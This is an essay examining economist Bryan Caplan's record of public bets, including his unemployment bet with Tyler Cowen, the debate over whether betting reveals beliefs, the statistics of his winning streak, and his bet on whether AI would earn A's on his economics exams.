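# Bryan Caplan's Public Bets as a Test of Forecasting Judgment

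## Why Caplan bets in public, and his unemployment bet with Tyler Cowen

Bryan Caplan is an economist at George Mason University, known for *The Myth of the Rational Voter* and *The Case Against Education*. He wrote for the blog EconLog from 2005 to 2022 and then started his own. Since 2007 he has made several dozen public bets with named opponents, and anyone can look up the terms, stakes and outcomes. The bets concern unemployment, elections, the European Union, climate, artificial intelligence and many other subjects, and he reports having won every one that has come due. When he introduced the new blog in *Bet On It*, he said that he had defended betting long before he had a record to brag about.

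Caplan usually bets trivial sums. He claims that betting in public improves argument and shows whose judgment to trust. Some of his closest colleagues disagree, and their quarrel was sharpest over a ten-dollar bet.

### Ten dollars against one

In September 2013 the United States was still recovering from the recession of 2007–09, and the unemployment rate was a little above 7%. Tyler Cowen, who teaches at George Mason with Caplan and co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, suspected that much of this unemployment was structural, meaning it came from lasting changes in the economy and would not go away as spending recovered. Caplan expected it to fade as it had after earlier slumps. He published the terms of their bet on Econlib (2013), the site that hosted EconLog. If the rate fell below 5% before 1 September 2033, Cowen would immediately owe Caplan $10. Otherwise, Caplan would owe Cowen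 $1 on that date. Caplan said these were the highest stakes Cowen would agree to.

At odds of 10 to 1, Cowen risked $10 against Caplan's $1. A bettor's break-even probability is the chance of winning at which he neither gains nor loses on average, and it equals his own stake divided by the sum of both stakes. If p is the chance that unemployment dips below 5% in time, Caplan's average gain in dollars is 10p − (1 − p), or 11p − 1. He would break even on average if p were 1/11, about 9%, while Cowen needed a 10/11 chance of winning, about 91%. So Caplan could have thought a fall below 5% unlikely and still have made a good bet. If he had put the chance at 50%, he would have expected to gain $4.50.

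The bet's terms also helped Caplan. He would win if the monthly unemployment rate fell below 5% even once in twenty years, even if it shot up again the next month. Cowen would then pay at once, whereas Caplan would pay only in 2033 if he lost. With inflation at 2% a year, a dollar Caplan paid then would be worth about 67 cents in 2013 money, which lowers his break-even chance of winning to about 6% if the win came early.

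The odds suggest that Caplan thought his chance of winning was above 9% and Cowen thought his was above 91%, but they don't show how far above. One result also can't show whether either man was well calibrated. Things that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Someone who takes Cowen's side of eleven such bets should expect to lose one, even if he is exactly right about the odds each time. Still, a loss at long odds is stronger evidence than a loss at even money. If a rival theory gave the fall in unemployment an 80% chance and Cowen's gave it 9%, then the fall should multiply the odds favoring the rival theory over Cowen's by almost nine.

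### The outside view, and how the bet ended

Caplan chose his side by taking what forecasters call the outside view, starting from long-run averages and ignoring most of what was peculiar to the moment. In *I Win My Long-Term Unemployment Bet with Tyler*, Caplan (2016) based his reasoning on a graph of US unemployment since 1948. Unemployment spikes without much warning, but after each peak it falls by about one percentage point a year. It had peaked at 10% around January 2010, so he expected 5% by January 2015. In *Why I Think I Win My Bets*, he described his general method as looking at the numbers, treating the latest news as trivia, and seeking out people who say that this time is different.

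Caplan's rule describes how fast unemployment falls, but the bet depended on how low it would go. A reader of the victory post pointed out that the rate had not gone below 5% from 1974 to 1997, long enough for Cowen to have won the same bet. Another noted that someone using the same reasoning in 1972 would have bet on a return below 3.8% and lost. Caplan acknowledged that unemployment had settled at a high level before, though "very rarely for a full two decades." A rough count supports him. About 7% of the twenty-year windows that start between 1948 and 1993 contain no reading under 5%, and all of these start in the first three years or so of the 1974–1997 spell. That would put Caplan's chance of winning near 93%.

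A statistician would warn against relying on that number, because sixty-five years contain only three non-overlapping twenty-year spans. But even on the harshest reading, one bad spell in three, Cowen was far short of the 91% he needed.

On 5 February 2016, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2016) gave the unemployment rate for January as 4.9%, after months at 5.0%. Caplan had won the bet with more than seventeen years to spare, though a year later than his rule predicted. One of his readers objected that unemployment might rise again and stay high until 2033, in which case Cowen would have been right despite losing the bet. That was a fair worry about the bet's wording, but the rate kept falling, to 3.5% in late 2019.

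### What Caplan thinks a bet does

Caplan's case for betting has three steps, which he set out most plainly on Econlib in August 2020. First, a bet turns a vague claim that is hard to refute, such as "something has broken in the labour market", into a specific one that is easy to refute, such as "unemployment will not fall below 5% before September 2033". Second, being wrong costs money, which gives people who have not thought much about a question a reason to keep quiet. Third, bets build track records over the years, from which even a casual reader can find out who is reliable.

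Caplan gives the most weight to track records. Writing on Econlib (2017), he granted that a single bet shows little, because someone who offers 1000 to 1 and loses may have been foolish about the odds but right about the issue. He compared a bet to a tennis match, which the weaker player sometimes wins, and a betting record to a tennis ranking. He argued that people need a ranking of commentators by accuracy because nobody has time to weigh every commentator's arguments.

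Alex Tabarrok, Cowen's co-author at Marginal Revolution, gave a better-known version of the second step in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). He was defending the forecaster Nate Silver, who had offered a critic a bet in the last days of the 2012 presidential election. The public editor of the *New York Times*, which ran Silver's blog, had objected. Tabarrok argued that a bet costs a bullshitter more than it costs an honest forecaster, so willingness to bet signals honest belief. He also answered the charge that a bettor acquires a stake in the outcome. Silver should have been willing to take either side at the odds his model implied, so a coin toss could decide which. Tabarrok proposed that the *Times* bet part of Silver's salary at those odds and not tell him which side he had until after the election. Silver would then profit from accuracy without having a reason to root for either candidate.

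Caplan turned the same ideas into a code of conduct, *The Bettor's Oath* (2012), modelled on the oath of the Night's Watch in *Game of Thrones*. Whoever takes it promises to bet on his words when challenged, or else to refine or retract them, and to give probabilities when asked. Bettors must put any reservations in the terms, before the result is known. The loser must pay promptly and never protest that he was "really right", and the winner must not shame him. Caplan gave a 3% probability that something in the oath would turn out to be wrong.

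Caplan wrote on Econlib (2021) that refusing to bet at all shows that "deep down, you know that you don't know what you're ..." In an earlier post, *The most profound way I changed my mind* (2016), he wrote that he had once thought bettors were fools but now thought non-bettors were knaves.

Refusing a bet does not always show that someone doubts their own claim. On Econlib in December 2024, Scott Sumner, another economist who blogged at EconLog, listed his reasons for not betting, and they did not include fear of being wrong. Small sums do not interest him, he dislikes taking money from friends, strangers may not pay, and a large bet would involve his wife's money as well as his own. He had given Donald Trump a 75% chance of winning the 2024 election when the betting markets stood at 60 to 65%, but he did not bet because opening an account was too much bother. A refusal is better evidence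 of doubt when someone has just professed near-certainty and turns down generous odds, which is the case Caplan's defenders usually have in mind. Even then, it is weaker evidence if only ten dollars is on offer. Readers have told Caplan more than once that he risks too little to boast of courage, and that the oath protects him from humiliation if he loses.

### Does money change what people say?

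Tabarrok asserted in 2013 that small bets cause people to change what they say, but he named no study. Two years later, political scientists published experiments testing a similar claim. Bullock, Gerber, Hill and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, asked Americans factual questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently, and paid some of them for correct answers. Payment shrank the gap between the parties by about 55% in the first experiment. In the second it shrank the gap by about 60%, and by about 80% when "don't know" also earned a little money. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot Be Serious*, found that paying for correct answers about the economy cut the partisan gap by about half. Rathje, Roozenbeek, Van Bavel and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, found a smaller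 effect. In four experiments, 3,364 Americans judged whether political headlines were true, and payment reduced partisan bias by about 30%. So some of what people profess is a show of support for their side, and modest sums remove part of it. The extra effect of paying for "don't know" fits Caplan's hope that the ignorant will mute themselves. But participants in these studies could only gain money, and they answered in private about facts already settled, without the reputation that a commentator has to maintain when making a public forecast.

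### Cowen's reply to losing

Cowen paid and conceded a mistake. He then argued on Marginal Revolution (2016) that the episode showed what is wrong with betting on ideas. He wrote that betting locks people into positions and makes them root for an outcome. In his view, the result becomes a matter of the bettors' relative status, and the winner celebrates when he should be looking harder at his own premises. Cowen concluded, "I feel I'm the one who won the bet," because he was the only one admitting what he had got wrong and still did not understand.

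Caplan responded to the passage clause by clause on Econlib. He agreed that a bet locks people into positions, but thought this was useful because it makes them state those positions. He argued that rooting for an outcome is harmless unless the bettor can influence it. He also thought bets ought to affect status, because losing one is a reason to trust the loser's theory and judgment somewhat less. As for celebrating, he replied that pundits who never specify what would count as losing also do it all the time.

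Caplan has the stronger argument on most points, but on the first he did not address the real danger. Several readers took Cowen to be worried that people find it harder to abandon a position once they have staked money and pride on it. Bettors can in principle buy their way out or take an offsetting bet, but pride is harder to offset. Caplan also did not keep the winner's half of the oath very well. He commended Cowen's courage but, in the same paragraph, called his confidence "extremely out of place."

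Cowen's other complaint was about the labour market itself. The official unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it can fall when people stop looking. The employment-to-population ratio avoids this problem. *Jobs Byte* (Baker, 2016) reports that the ratio was 59.6% in January 2016, the highest of the recovery but still more than 3 percentage points below its level before the recession. Cowen took the shortfall as a sign that something structural had changed, and said he had been wrong to emphasise unemployment over other measures.

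The economist and blogger Noah Smith disagreed in a post titled *Yes, the cyclicalists really won the bet* (2016). An ageing population lowers the overall ratio whatever the state of the economy, since more people are retired. Cowen had a partial answer, because the ratio for prime-age workers had not fully recovered either. It returned to its pre-recession level by early 2020, so Cowen would also have lost a twenty-year bet on that measure. His complaint was still reasonable in February 2016, but the loser's half of the oath rules out counting it as a win. The caveat about people leaving the workforce belonged in the terms of the bet, and at least one reader had raised it within a day of the original post.

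### Why not simply get rich?

Caplan and Cowen had been arguing about the duty to bet since 2009, when Cowen called it a "tax upon ideas" and said that people's investment portfolios are their real bets. Caplan (2009) answered that it was a tax on false ideas, and on refusing to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. Cowen later made a stronger objection, arguing that anyone who sees the future better than others should be trading in financial markets to make a fortune, and that a person who doesn't do so has no special foresight, however many bets he wins from friends.

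Caplan replies that markets reward a narrow kind of knowledge. He asks readers to imagine knowing in March 2020 how GDP, unemployment and coronavirus deaths would change in every country. Given that knowledge, he would have expected share prices to fall by at least two thirds and stay there. He would have lost everything betting on this, because prices had almost fully recovered by August. Knowing which company would make the first vaccine was more useful for getting rich than knowing when the vaccine would arrive.

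In 2021 Caplan added that investors may already agree with him. If they expect unemployment to fall to 4%, share prices reflect it, and he can be right about unemployment without being able to profit from shares. He can still win money from a person who disagrees. This works as a defence of betting on unemployment, but if Caplan's forecast matches the market's, a win shows only that he knows more than his opponent, not that he knows more than anyone who reads market prices. That may be enough for a reader choosing between two commentators, though it doesn't establish foresight.

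### Hedged bets

A separate objection is that bets may not reveal beliefs at all. Smith argued this in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013), using two bets of his own. The economist Brad DeLong had given him 50 to 1 against US inflation going over 5% by July 2015. Taken alone, this bet suggests that Smith thought the chance was above 1 in 51, or about 2%. But Smith had also bet the other way with the investor Patrick Chovanec, giving 25 to 1. With one pizza dinner as the unit, he would win 50 dinners from DeLong and lose 25 to Chovanec if inflation went over 5%, and break even if it didn't, so he could not lose overall, whatever he believed. His general point, which comes from finance, is that the risk of any asset, including a bet, depends on what else its owner holds. For example, someone might bet on a politician they dread, as a consolation if that politician wins.

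Tabarrok accepted the example but denied that it was typical. He wrote on Marginal Revolution (2013) that most bets create an asset that exists nowhere else, so there is nothing to hedge them with. Caplan replied on Econlib that people keep separate mental accounts, so they think about inflation when they bet on inflation but leave their portfolios unchanged for years. Those portfolios, he argued, are consistent with almost any set of opinions. Cowen used the idea of separate accounts against Caplan, arguing that if people barely notice small changes in their wealth, they can make a small bet for the pleasure of it, much as they cheer for a team.

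Smith's objection has little force against the unemployment bet. Neither man had any obvious way to trade on whether unemployment would fall below 5% by 2033, and ten dollars would not hedge much. Cowen's objection is much stronger. At these stakes, he could offer 10 to 1 for fun or to end a conversation, without being 91% sure he would win. After losing, he joked that he had never spent ten dollars that made another person so happy. More pride than money was at stake, and the odds did not measure it.

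Eli Dourado, an economist who joined the exchange in 2013, took a position between the two camps. In *Some points on betting*, he accepted that hedging can hide beliefs and added another reason not to bet: people whose careers depend on their ideas already risk a great deal on being right, and a bet adds to that risk. But he thought the prospect of winning should often outweigh these drawbacks, so observers can still learn something from a refusal. That seems about right, and it is a much milder judgment than calling non-bettors knaves.

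His doubt about betting was different. He wrote that a norm of betting probably pushes people to repeat conventional views so that no one will challenge them, and that some badly founded claims turn out to be true. Cowen had made a similar appeal to history, arguing that science and journalism had succeeded mostly without personal bets. The economist Robin Hanson, who had converted Caplan to betting, quoted Cowen's argument in *Suspecting Truth-Hiders* and paraphrased it less kindly as an appeal to the fact that most existing institutions tolerate a lot of hypocrisy. The history does not show how much would be lost if people with speculative views stopped sharing them. Caplan's own method gives some reason to take this worry seriously. He bets that long-run averages will hold, so a commentator who keeps taking the other side at even odds will usually lose, even if their warnings about a rare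 break from those averages are worth hearing.

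## Twenty-three wins and what they measure

Caplan concedes that one bet shows little, so his case rests on the whole record. In April 2016 he published an inventory of 22 bets, with nine won, none lost and thirteen still open. He had 14 wins by June 2017, 17 by early 2018 and 19 when he published *This betting victory brings my record to 19 wins, 0 losses* (2019). He won his twentieth on New Year's Day 2020. He then put the inventory in a public spreadsheet and wrote on Econlib (2020) that he would "almost surely" lose eventually, because he was going to keep betting. He won his 21st that August, after Elizabeth Warren failed to get even the vice-presidential nomination.

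The count later reached 23, the figure the statistician Andrew Gelman discusses in *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*. In March 2024, *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), a set of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, still described him as unbeaten after more than 20 bets. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a new bet without updating the count or mentioning a loss.

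Caplan won two bets against Nathaniel Bechhofer on the 2016 presidential election, although one of his posts seems to report a loss. The day after the election, Caplan (2016) wrote that his record was intact, then added that he was "especially disappointed to lose to Bechhofer." Bechhofer had given him 2 to 1 that Hillary Clinton would win, and had also bet that Donald Trump would concede by Saturday. Caplan took the other side of both. He had wanted to lose, and a reader asked whether he meant that he was sorry Bechhofer had lost, which is the only reading that fits. Counting both bets as wins also matches his later total. He had nine wins in April 2016, and then won a bet when Ted Cruz failed to get the Republican nomination, the two bets with Bechhofer, a bet that the Libertarian Gary Johnson would get less than 5% of the vote, and a bet on Barack Obama's immigration orders that closed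 on 1 June 2017. That makes the 14 wins he reported two weeks later.

The bets cover elections, inflation, unemployment, Ebola, deaths from riots and terrorism in France, college enrolment and India's birth rate, among other things. Most are for $100 or less at even odds. The table shows eight of them, with Caplan's break-even probability worked out from the stakes.

| Made | Caplan wins if | His stake / opponent's | Break-even | Result |
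|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Ron Paul is not the next US president | $200 / $1 | 99.5% | Won |
| 2008 | No large member leaves the EU before 2020 | $100 / $100 | 50% | Won by a month |
| 2008 | Gasoline costs $3.00 or less, in 2008 dollars, in January 2018 | $100 / $100 | 50% | Won easily |
| 2009 | Unemployment in 15 EU countries averages at least 1.5 points above the US rate, 2009–18 | $100 / $100 | 50% | Won |
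| 2013 | US inflation never exceeds 5% through 2015 | $100 / $3 | 97% | Won |
| 2014 | The world is at most 0.05°C warmer in 2015–29 than in 2000–14 | $333.33 / $1,000 | 25% | Open, far behind |
| By April 2016 | Hillary Clinton loses the 2016 election | 2 to 1 in his favour | 33% | Won |
| About 2017 | Elizabeth Warren is not elected president in 2020 | $100 / $50 | 67% | Won |

### Gasoline at four dollars

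In July 2008 regular gasoline cost $4.06 a gallon in the United States. Cowen had complained that people were predicting commodity prices by extending past trends, a method they would scoff at in almost any other context. Caplan replied on Econlib (2008) that the method fails only for the narrow class of assets that are cheap to store and trade and have roughly steady production costs. He wrote that commodity prices had spiked many times in 150 years and that none of the spikes had lasted. He bet $100 at even odds that gasoline would cost $3.00 or less in January 2018, after adjusting for inflation. Cowen and another economist, David Balan, accepted the same day.

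To win, Caplan needed the real price to fall by 26%. The next day Caplan (2008) looked up oil futures, contracts that fix a price now for delivery later, and found little decline over the following eight years. His colleague John Nye pointed out that with 3% inflation, a flat dollar price would still mean a real fall of about 20%, which would have left gasoline near $3.25. Caplan admitted that he needed a slightly larger fall, but noted that hardly anyone traded the longest contracts and said he was not too worried. So he had bet at even odds, and the best available market forecast was slightly against him.

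According to Caplan's post *I Win My Long-Run Gas Price Bet* (2018), inflation had raised the bet's threshold to $3.417 by January 2018, and the average gas price was $2.555. Balan paid and said he had "extra" lost, because he had expected to win comfortably as China and other developing countries grew richer.

Caplan's bet was riskier than the margin suggests. Gasoline averaged about $3.50 from 2011 to 2013, so he would have lost the same bet with a five-year term. He might have lost the ten-year version too if fracking had not raised American oil production. Still, this win is more impressive than most of his others because he made a definite forecast against two economists and a futures market and was right by a wide margin.

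### Britain leaves a month late

In *America Alone*, the columnist Mark Steyn cited a US National Intelligence Council prediction that the European Union would collapse by 2020, and called the prediction rather cautious. Caplan (2008) offered to bet $100 at even odds that none of the thirteen members with more than 10 million people would officially withdraw before 1 January 2020. A Scottish reader put the chance that any of them would leave below 5%, and probably below 1%. Steyn accepted the bet and suggested raising the stake to $1,000. Caplan declined, writing on Econlib (2008) that his wife would get mad at him, and made three $100 bets, with Steyn, his co-blogger David Henderson and a reader.

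Britain voted to leave in June 2016, and Steyn seemed to be declaring victory. Caplan (2016) now expected to lose, but said he would pay only when Parliament voted for unilateral exit or the EU removed Britain as a member. By November he said he would pay only when Britain officially left. This second version was closer to the written terms. The difference could have mattered, because in March 2017 Parliament authorised the government to give notice of withdrawal. The exit date, first set for March 2019, slipped three times, and Britain left on 31 January 2020.

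On Econlib (2020), Caplan said that he had clearly been lucky. He recalled an observation by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert forecasts, that experts plead bad luck when they are barely wrong but claim skill when they are barely right. Caplan did claim to have foreseen that any attempt to leave would meet a long series of obstacles.

The terms did not capture the original disagreement very well. Steyn had predicted the collapse of the EU, and Caplan substituted a much smaller event to tempt him into a bet. If Britain had left in December, Steyn would have collected $100 and still been wrong about the collapse. Steyn conceded gracefully in a column that Caplan quotes. He had thought the bet was about whether voters would turn against the EU, and in Britain a majority did. Henderson had made no dramatic prediction and just thought Caplan's terms were too generous. He was the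 unlucky one of the three.

Caplan also wrote that he had spent far too much time over the previous two years wondering if he could save his perfect record, and that he would keep this in mind before betting again. His later wins deserve a slight discount because a man protecting a streak has a motive to avoid close questions. One reader told him that a bettor who never loses is passing up too many opportunities, and that 50 wins and 10 losses would be a much better record than 20–0. At equal stakes, the 50–10 record would earn twice as much.

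### The climate bet

In June 2014 the economist Yoram Bauman bet Caplan that the world would keep warming. The bet compares the average global temperature for 2015–29 with the average for 2000–14, using figures from NOAA, the US agency that monitors the oceans and atmosphere. Caplan wins if the rise is 0.05°C or less. He asked for odds of 2 to 1, and Bauman gave him 3 to 1, then gave Tabarrok 5 to 1 on the same question. Bauman also proposed doubling the stakes every year until somebody gave in, but Caplan declined.

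Caplan is losing the temperature bet badly. The dividing line is 0.68°C above the twentieth-century average, and the first eleven years, through 2025, were 1.01°C above that average. For Caplan to win, the four years from 2026 to 2029 would have to average about 0.25°C below the twentieth-century level. That is some 1.25°C colder than the previous eleven years and would take something like a nuclear winter. In 2018 Caplan said he would not start fretting until 2025 or so.

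Caplan's usual method, taking the outside view, helped him less here than it seems, because he still had to choose which long-run average to start from. Temperatures had been climbing since the 1970s, and the UN's climate panel had projected about 0.2°C of warming per decade, or 0.3°C between the two periods in the bet. The news in 2014 was that warming had slowed. If Caplan had ignored that news and trusted the trend, as he did with gasoline, he would have been on Bauman's side.

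All the same, at 3 to 1 he could sensibly have taken the bet while giving himself only a 30% chance.

### From wins to calibration

If each bet had been a coin toss, the chance of 23 straight wins would be about 1 in 8.4 million, so luck alone is not a plausible explanation for the streak. But the chance rises steeply if the bets were easier to win. With a 90% chance of winning each bet, Caplan would win all 23 about 9% of the time, and with a 95% chance, about 31%. If his average chance was below about 88%, he would win them all less than one time in twenty, assuming the bets were independent.

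The uneven odds make little difference to the coin-toss figure. Caplan gave long odds against Ron Paul and high inflation, and 2 to 1 against Warren, but he received 10 to 1 from Cowen and 2 to 1 from Bechhofer. If his chance of winning each of these five bets had been the break-even probability, he would have won all five about 1 time in 51, compared with 1 in 32 for five coin tosses.

The record doesn't show how confident Caplan was. Someone hoping to profit from a bet at even odds would take it whether he put his chance of winning at 51% or 99%. The inventory lists stakes, odds and dates, but no probabilities to compare with the results. If Caplan had privately given himself a 70% chance each time, he should have expected about 16 wins, and getting 23 would mean he was badly underconfident. If he had given himself a 98% chance, he should have expected 22 or 23, and his confidence would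 have been about right.

The Brier score averages the squared gaps between stated probabilities and outcomes, so it can't be calculated from a record of wins alone. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives five events chances of 95%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, and all of them happen except the one at 70%. The squared gaps are 0.0025, 0.01, 0.04, 0.49 and 0.16, which average about 0.14. Someone who said 99% every time would score about 0.20, because the squared gap for the one miss is 0.98. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. The first forecaster does better than the second even though both expected all five events and were right about the same four. Caplan's 23 wins would give him a score of 0.16 if he had said 60% each time and 0.0025 if he had said 95%.

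Five forecasts are far too few to judge calibration. A useful record would have dozens at each level of confidence, and some would have to fail. If a forecaster says 80% fifty times, about ten of those events should not happen. A reader of Econlib suggested in January 2021 that Caplan make 50 or 100 predictions for the year, give each a probability and publish the results, as the blogger Scott Alexander does. That would also have answered Caplan's question on Econlib (2020) a few months earlier about what would confirm his "superior sagacity" if 21 straight wins on so many topics did not.

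### Which bets, and against whom

Caplan's claim is mostly about judgment, though, and he could have good judgment even if no one can measure his calibration. Sumner tried to estimate how much of the record judgment explains. On Econlib in January 2020, when the count was 20–0, he wrote that he would have taken most of the same positions and expected to win about 16. He still found the record extraordinary because very few public intellectuals have published 20 bets, whereas millions of people invest in shares, so a few dozen will have amazing records by luck. Sumner's estimate implies an 80% chance per bet, which would produce 20 straight wins about once in 87 tries, so either Caplan was quite lucky or his bets were safer than Sumner thought.

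Some of the bets were very safe. The economist Robert Murphy bet $100 at even odds that US inflation would reach 10% within about six years. In *I Win My Inflation Bet with Robert Murphy* (2016), Caplan wrote that he had been eager to bet because the prices of inflation-protected government bonds consistently implied very low inflation. The journalist Steven Pearlstein took even odds on Ted Cruz winning the Republican nomination. When Caplan (2016) announced the result, a reader asked why anyone would do that when a prediction market would have paid 10 to 1. If the reader was right about those odds, Caplan had around a 90% chance of winning. A 50% chance of winning is therefore the wrong benchmark for bets like these.

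Commenting on Sumner's post, the commentator Richard Hanania objected more generally that Caplan picks his opponents, and that beating the market or an expert consensus would be more impressive than beating the silliest predictions he can find online. Caplan hardly denies picking them. He has said that he rushes to bet when he notices someone treating hyperbole as literal truth. But some opponents were serious. When American unemployment rose above Europe's in 2009, Caplan bet that Europe's would be higher over the next decade. The writers he first challenged turned him down, but the Australian economist John Quiggin accepted after getting a margin of 1.5 percentage points. In *My bet with Bryan Caplan* (2010), Quiggin estimated that Europe's rate had been 0.3 points below America's in the first year, though Caplan eventually won the bet.

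Gelman's reading is close to Hanania's but kinder. He thought Caplan got lucky on a couple of bets, but that 21 out of 23 would still have been impressive. In his view, Caplan is skilled at choosing which bets to make. People come to Caplan with strong, unrealistic opinions, and he turns them into bets. That is a real skill, and pundits could use more of it, but it is different from being right about whatever question a reader cares about, which is what Caplan wants the record to show. Judging that would also require knowing which bets he turned down, and a commenter on Gelman's post noted that Caplan has never said how many there were. Caplan could point to the Bettor's Oath, but he still decides what to state and what terms to accept.

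Another commenter on Gelman's post thought people bet against Caplan because the stakes are small. If his opponents took their bets as lightly as Cowen may have taken his, the record does not even show that they were overconfident.

### A shared lean

In most of his bets, Caplan expects long-run patterns to return. Several readers have noticed that he usually bets on the status quo. When Henderson (2022) conceded a bet that college enrolment would fall by more than a tenth in a decade (it rose from 29.6% to 30.4% of 18- to 24-year-olds), one reader concluded that betting on the status quo at even odds always pays. This is nearly right, but in the gasoline and unemployment bets Caplan predicted large changes from conditions at the time.

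That makes the bets less independent than their variety suggests, and a perfect record less surprising. Suppose there was an 80% chance that the old patterns would mostly hold over these years, giving Caplan a 98% chance of winning each bet, and a 20% chance of upheaval, giving him only a 60% chance. His average chance per bet is then about 90%. If the bets were independent, he would win all 23 about 10% of the time. With the shared risk, he would win them all about 50% of the time. Sumner's explanation of the economic bets also suggests they were linked. He thinks Caplan won them mostly by having the right model of the economy, which would mean that several wins came from one good idea.

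In Caplan's favour, his record survived a financial crisis, the Brexit vote, Trump's election and a pandemic. He admitted in August 2020 that he had not foreseen the pandemic or the stock market's recovery from it, but he had no bets on either.

The tally also leaves out bets that are still open. This rule works against Caplan on many of his bets. If he bets that something won't happen by a certain date, he can lose at any time but can usually win only at the end. The rule helps him on the climate bet, because even a hopeless position stays off the tally until 2029 is over. It also helps him on his $500 bet, announced in *AI Bet!* (2023), that no AI would earn A's on his exams by January 2029. Three months later, in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning but did not concede. If he loses both bets and nothing else changes, he will be 23–2, still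 a 92% success rate. The money would look worse, since he stands to lose $833 on the two bets and most of his wins brought in $100 or less.

The Metaculus collection provides some of the information missing from the inventory. Users can give probabilities on its nine questions, which cover Caplan's bets on growth, climate, college attendance and other subjects. Some of the questions run to 2045. When the bets close, the forecasts will show how hard each one looked beforehand, though only from 2024 onwards. Readers could check Caplan's own calibration only if he gave probabilities too.

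## The bet that no AI would earn A's on his exams

Caplan has published something close to a probability for one of his bets. In a March 2023 post, he described the grades he had expected AI to earn on his exams by 2029. In the same post, having seen a new model's answers, he gave a nearly opposite forecast, stated as his chance of winning $500 on the question.

### From a D to a bet

In December 2022, Cowen kept emailing Caplan praise for ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had just released. Tabarrok told him that existing AIs could already outdo most of their economics students. Caplan predicted a C-, the grade he gives students who repeat relevant slogans without much comprehension, and gave ChatGPT his Fall 2022 midterm in labor economics. The exam had six true-or-false questions worth 10 points each, with 8 of the 10 for the explanation, and two short essays worth 20 each. An A required 60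 points. Caplan reported in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* that ChatGPT scored 31, a D.

Caplan admitted that he had not graded blind, but he trusted the result more than anything he had read from fans, and it strengthened his suspicion that they show only the best output. Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at the research group Epoch AI, recounts what followed in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Caplan that for most of his life an AI that could get a D on such an exam would have been science fiction. He compared GPT, the model behind the chatbot, to a chess-playing horse that people call unimpressive because it wins only three games in ten. Caplan granted that a D was impressive in some sense but said he couldn't get excited about it. Barnett then offered him a bet.

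Caplan published the terms in January 2023. By 30 January 2029 he will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which gets one try at each. Caplan grades the answers as if a student had written them. If at least five of the six earn an A or A-, Caplan owes Barnett $500. Otherwise Barnett owes him $500. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, or to another economist both men accept, who can throw out the exam and replace it with the next most recent one. If more than four exams are thrown out, the bet is cancelled and Barnett gets his money back.

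Barnett prepaid his $500, so for the odds to be even, Caplan must return it and add $500 of his own if he loses. If either man can't comply because of death or incapacity, Caplan's heirs keep the money. Caplan wrote that the terms already compensated Barnett for expected inflation, though the sums show no adjustment. If Caplan could earn 4% a year on Barnett's money, he would need only about a 37% chance of winning to break even, instead of 50%.

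He again took the outside view, putting the base rate for new technologies "grossly overpromising and underdelivering" at 95% or more. He said AI fandom looked like mass hysteria, and cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's maxim that nothing is as important as you think it is while you are thinking about it. But the base rate for overpromising doesn't bear very directly on exams, because an AI could ace every midterm at George Mason and still disappoint the people who expected it to transform the economy.

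### An A within three months

OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023, and a reader named Collin Gray ran the labor midterm through it. Caplan gave its answers 73 out of 100, which was an A and would have been the fourth-highest score in the class.

One exam question was whether Paul Krugman regards job losses from rising productivity in one industry as a market failure that justifies regulation. ChatGPT had answered yes and earned 2 points. GPT-4 answered no, with the explanation that Krugman sees such losses as a natural result of technological progress, and earned all 10. Another question was whether car mechanics' wages will definitely rise if the government starts licensing them and the quality of their work doesn't improve. Caplan's answer is yes because licensing reduces the supply of mechanics and nothing reduces the demand for them. GPT-4 answered no, on the grounds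 that customers may refuse to pay more for the same quality, and got 3 out of 10. It made much the same mistake when Barnett tried the exam. One of Barnett's readers defended the answer, arguing that "definitely" is too strong because a license might be so easy to get that no mechanic drops out.

Barnett graded his own run of the exam and gave it a 66, also an A. The two scores are not strictly comparable, since GPT-4 wrote different answers each time. Still, Caplan had bet on a low grade and gave the higher score, which is some reassurance that his stake in the bet did not bias his grading.

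Both of GPT-4's perfect scores in Caplan's test came on questions about what a named author had written, where a model trained on a large share of the internet has an advantage over a student. Replacing those two scores with its average on the other true-or-false questions lowers the total to 63.5, which is still an A.

Caplan first suspected that GPT-4's training data included his January post, which contained the questions and model answers. Friends who knew the field assured him that it did not. On 3 April, he published a better check in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023). It used an exam he had just written for a new course on economic problems and public policies, for which he had set no earlier exams. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class.

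One question imagined a pandemic policy that saves 800,000 life-years but lowers everyone's quality of life by 1% for a year, and asked how large the population must be before the harm outweighs the benefit. GPT-4 correctly divided 800,000 by 0.01 and got 80 million. There was no answer key online for it to copy. Although the exam was new, Caplan's other writing could still have helped. Another question asked for his argument in a published essay on unpaid internships, and GPT-4 may well have been trained on the essay or discussions of it. Students are likewise expected to study the assigned reading before an exam. Caplan compared himself to doubting Thomas, who believed only after touching the wounds.

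### A forecast turned upside down

Caplan wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B three years later and a 50/50 mix of A's and B's by 2029. Under that last forecast, if each of the six exams independently had an equal chance of an A or a B, there would be 64 equally likely sequences of grades, six with exactly five A's and one with six. Barnett's chance of winning would therefore be 7/64, or about 11%, and Caplan's about 89%.

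After the test, Caplan put his chance of winning at 10–15%. His odds had gone from 8 to 1 in his favor to somewhere between 6 to 1 and 9 to 1 against him. The new figure makes sense if an AI had around a 90% chance of an A on each exam. That was a reasonable estimate for the best model of 2029, since the best model of 2023 had just beaten the cutoff by 13 points.

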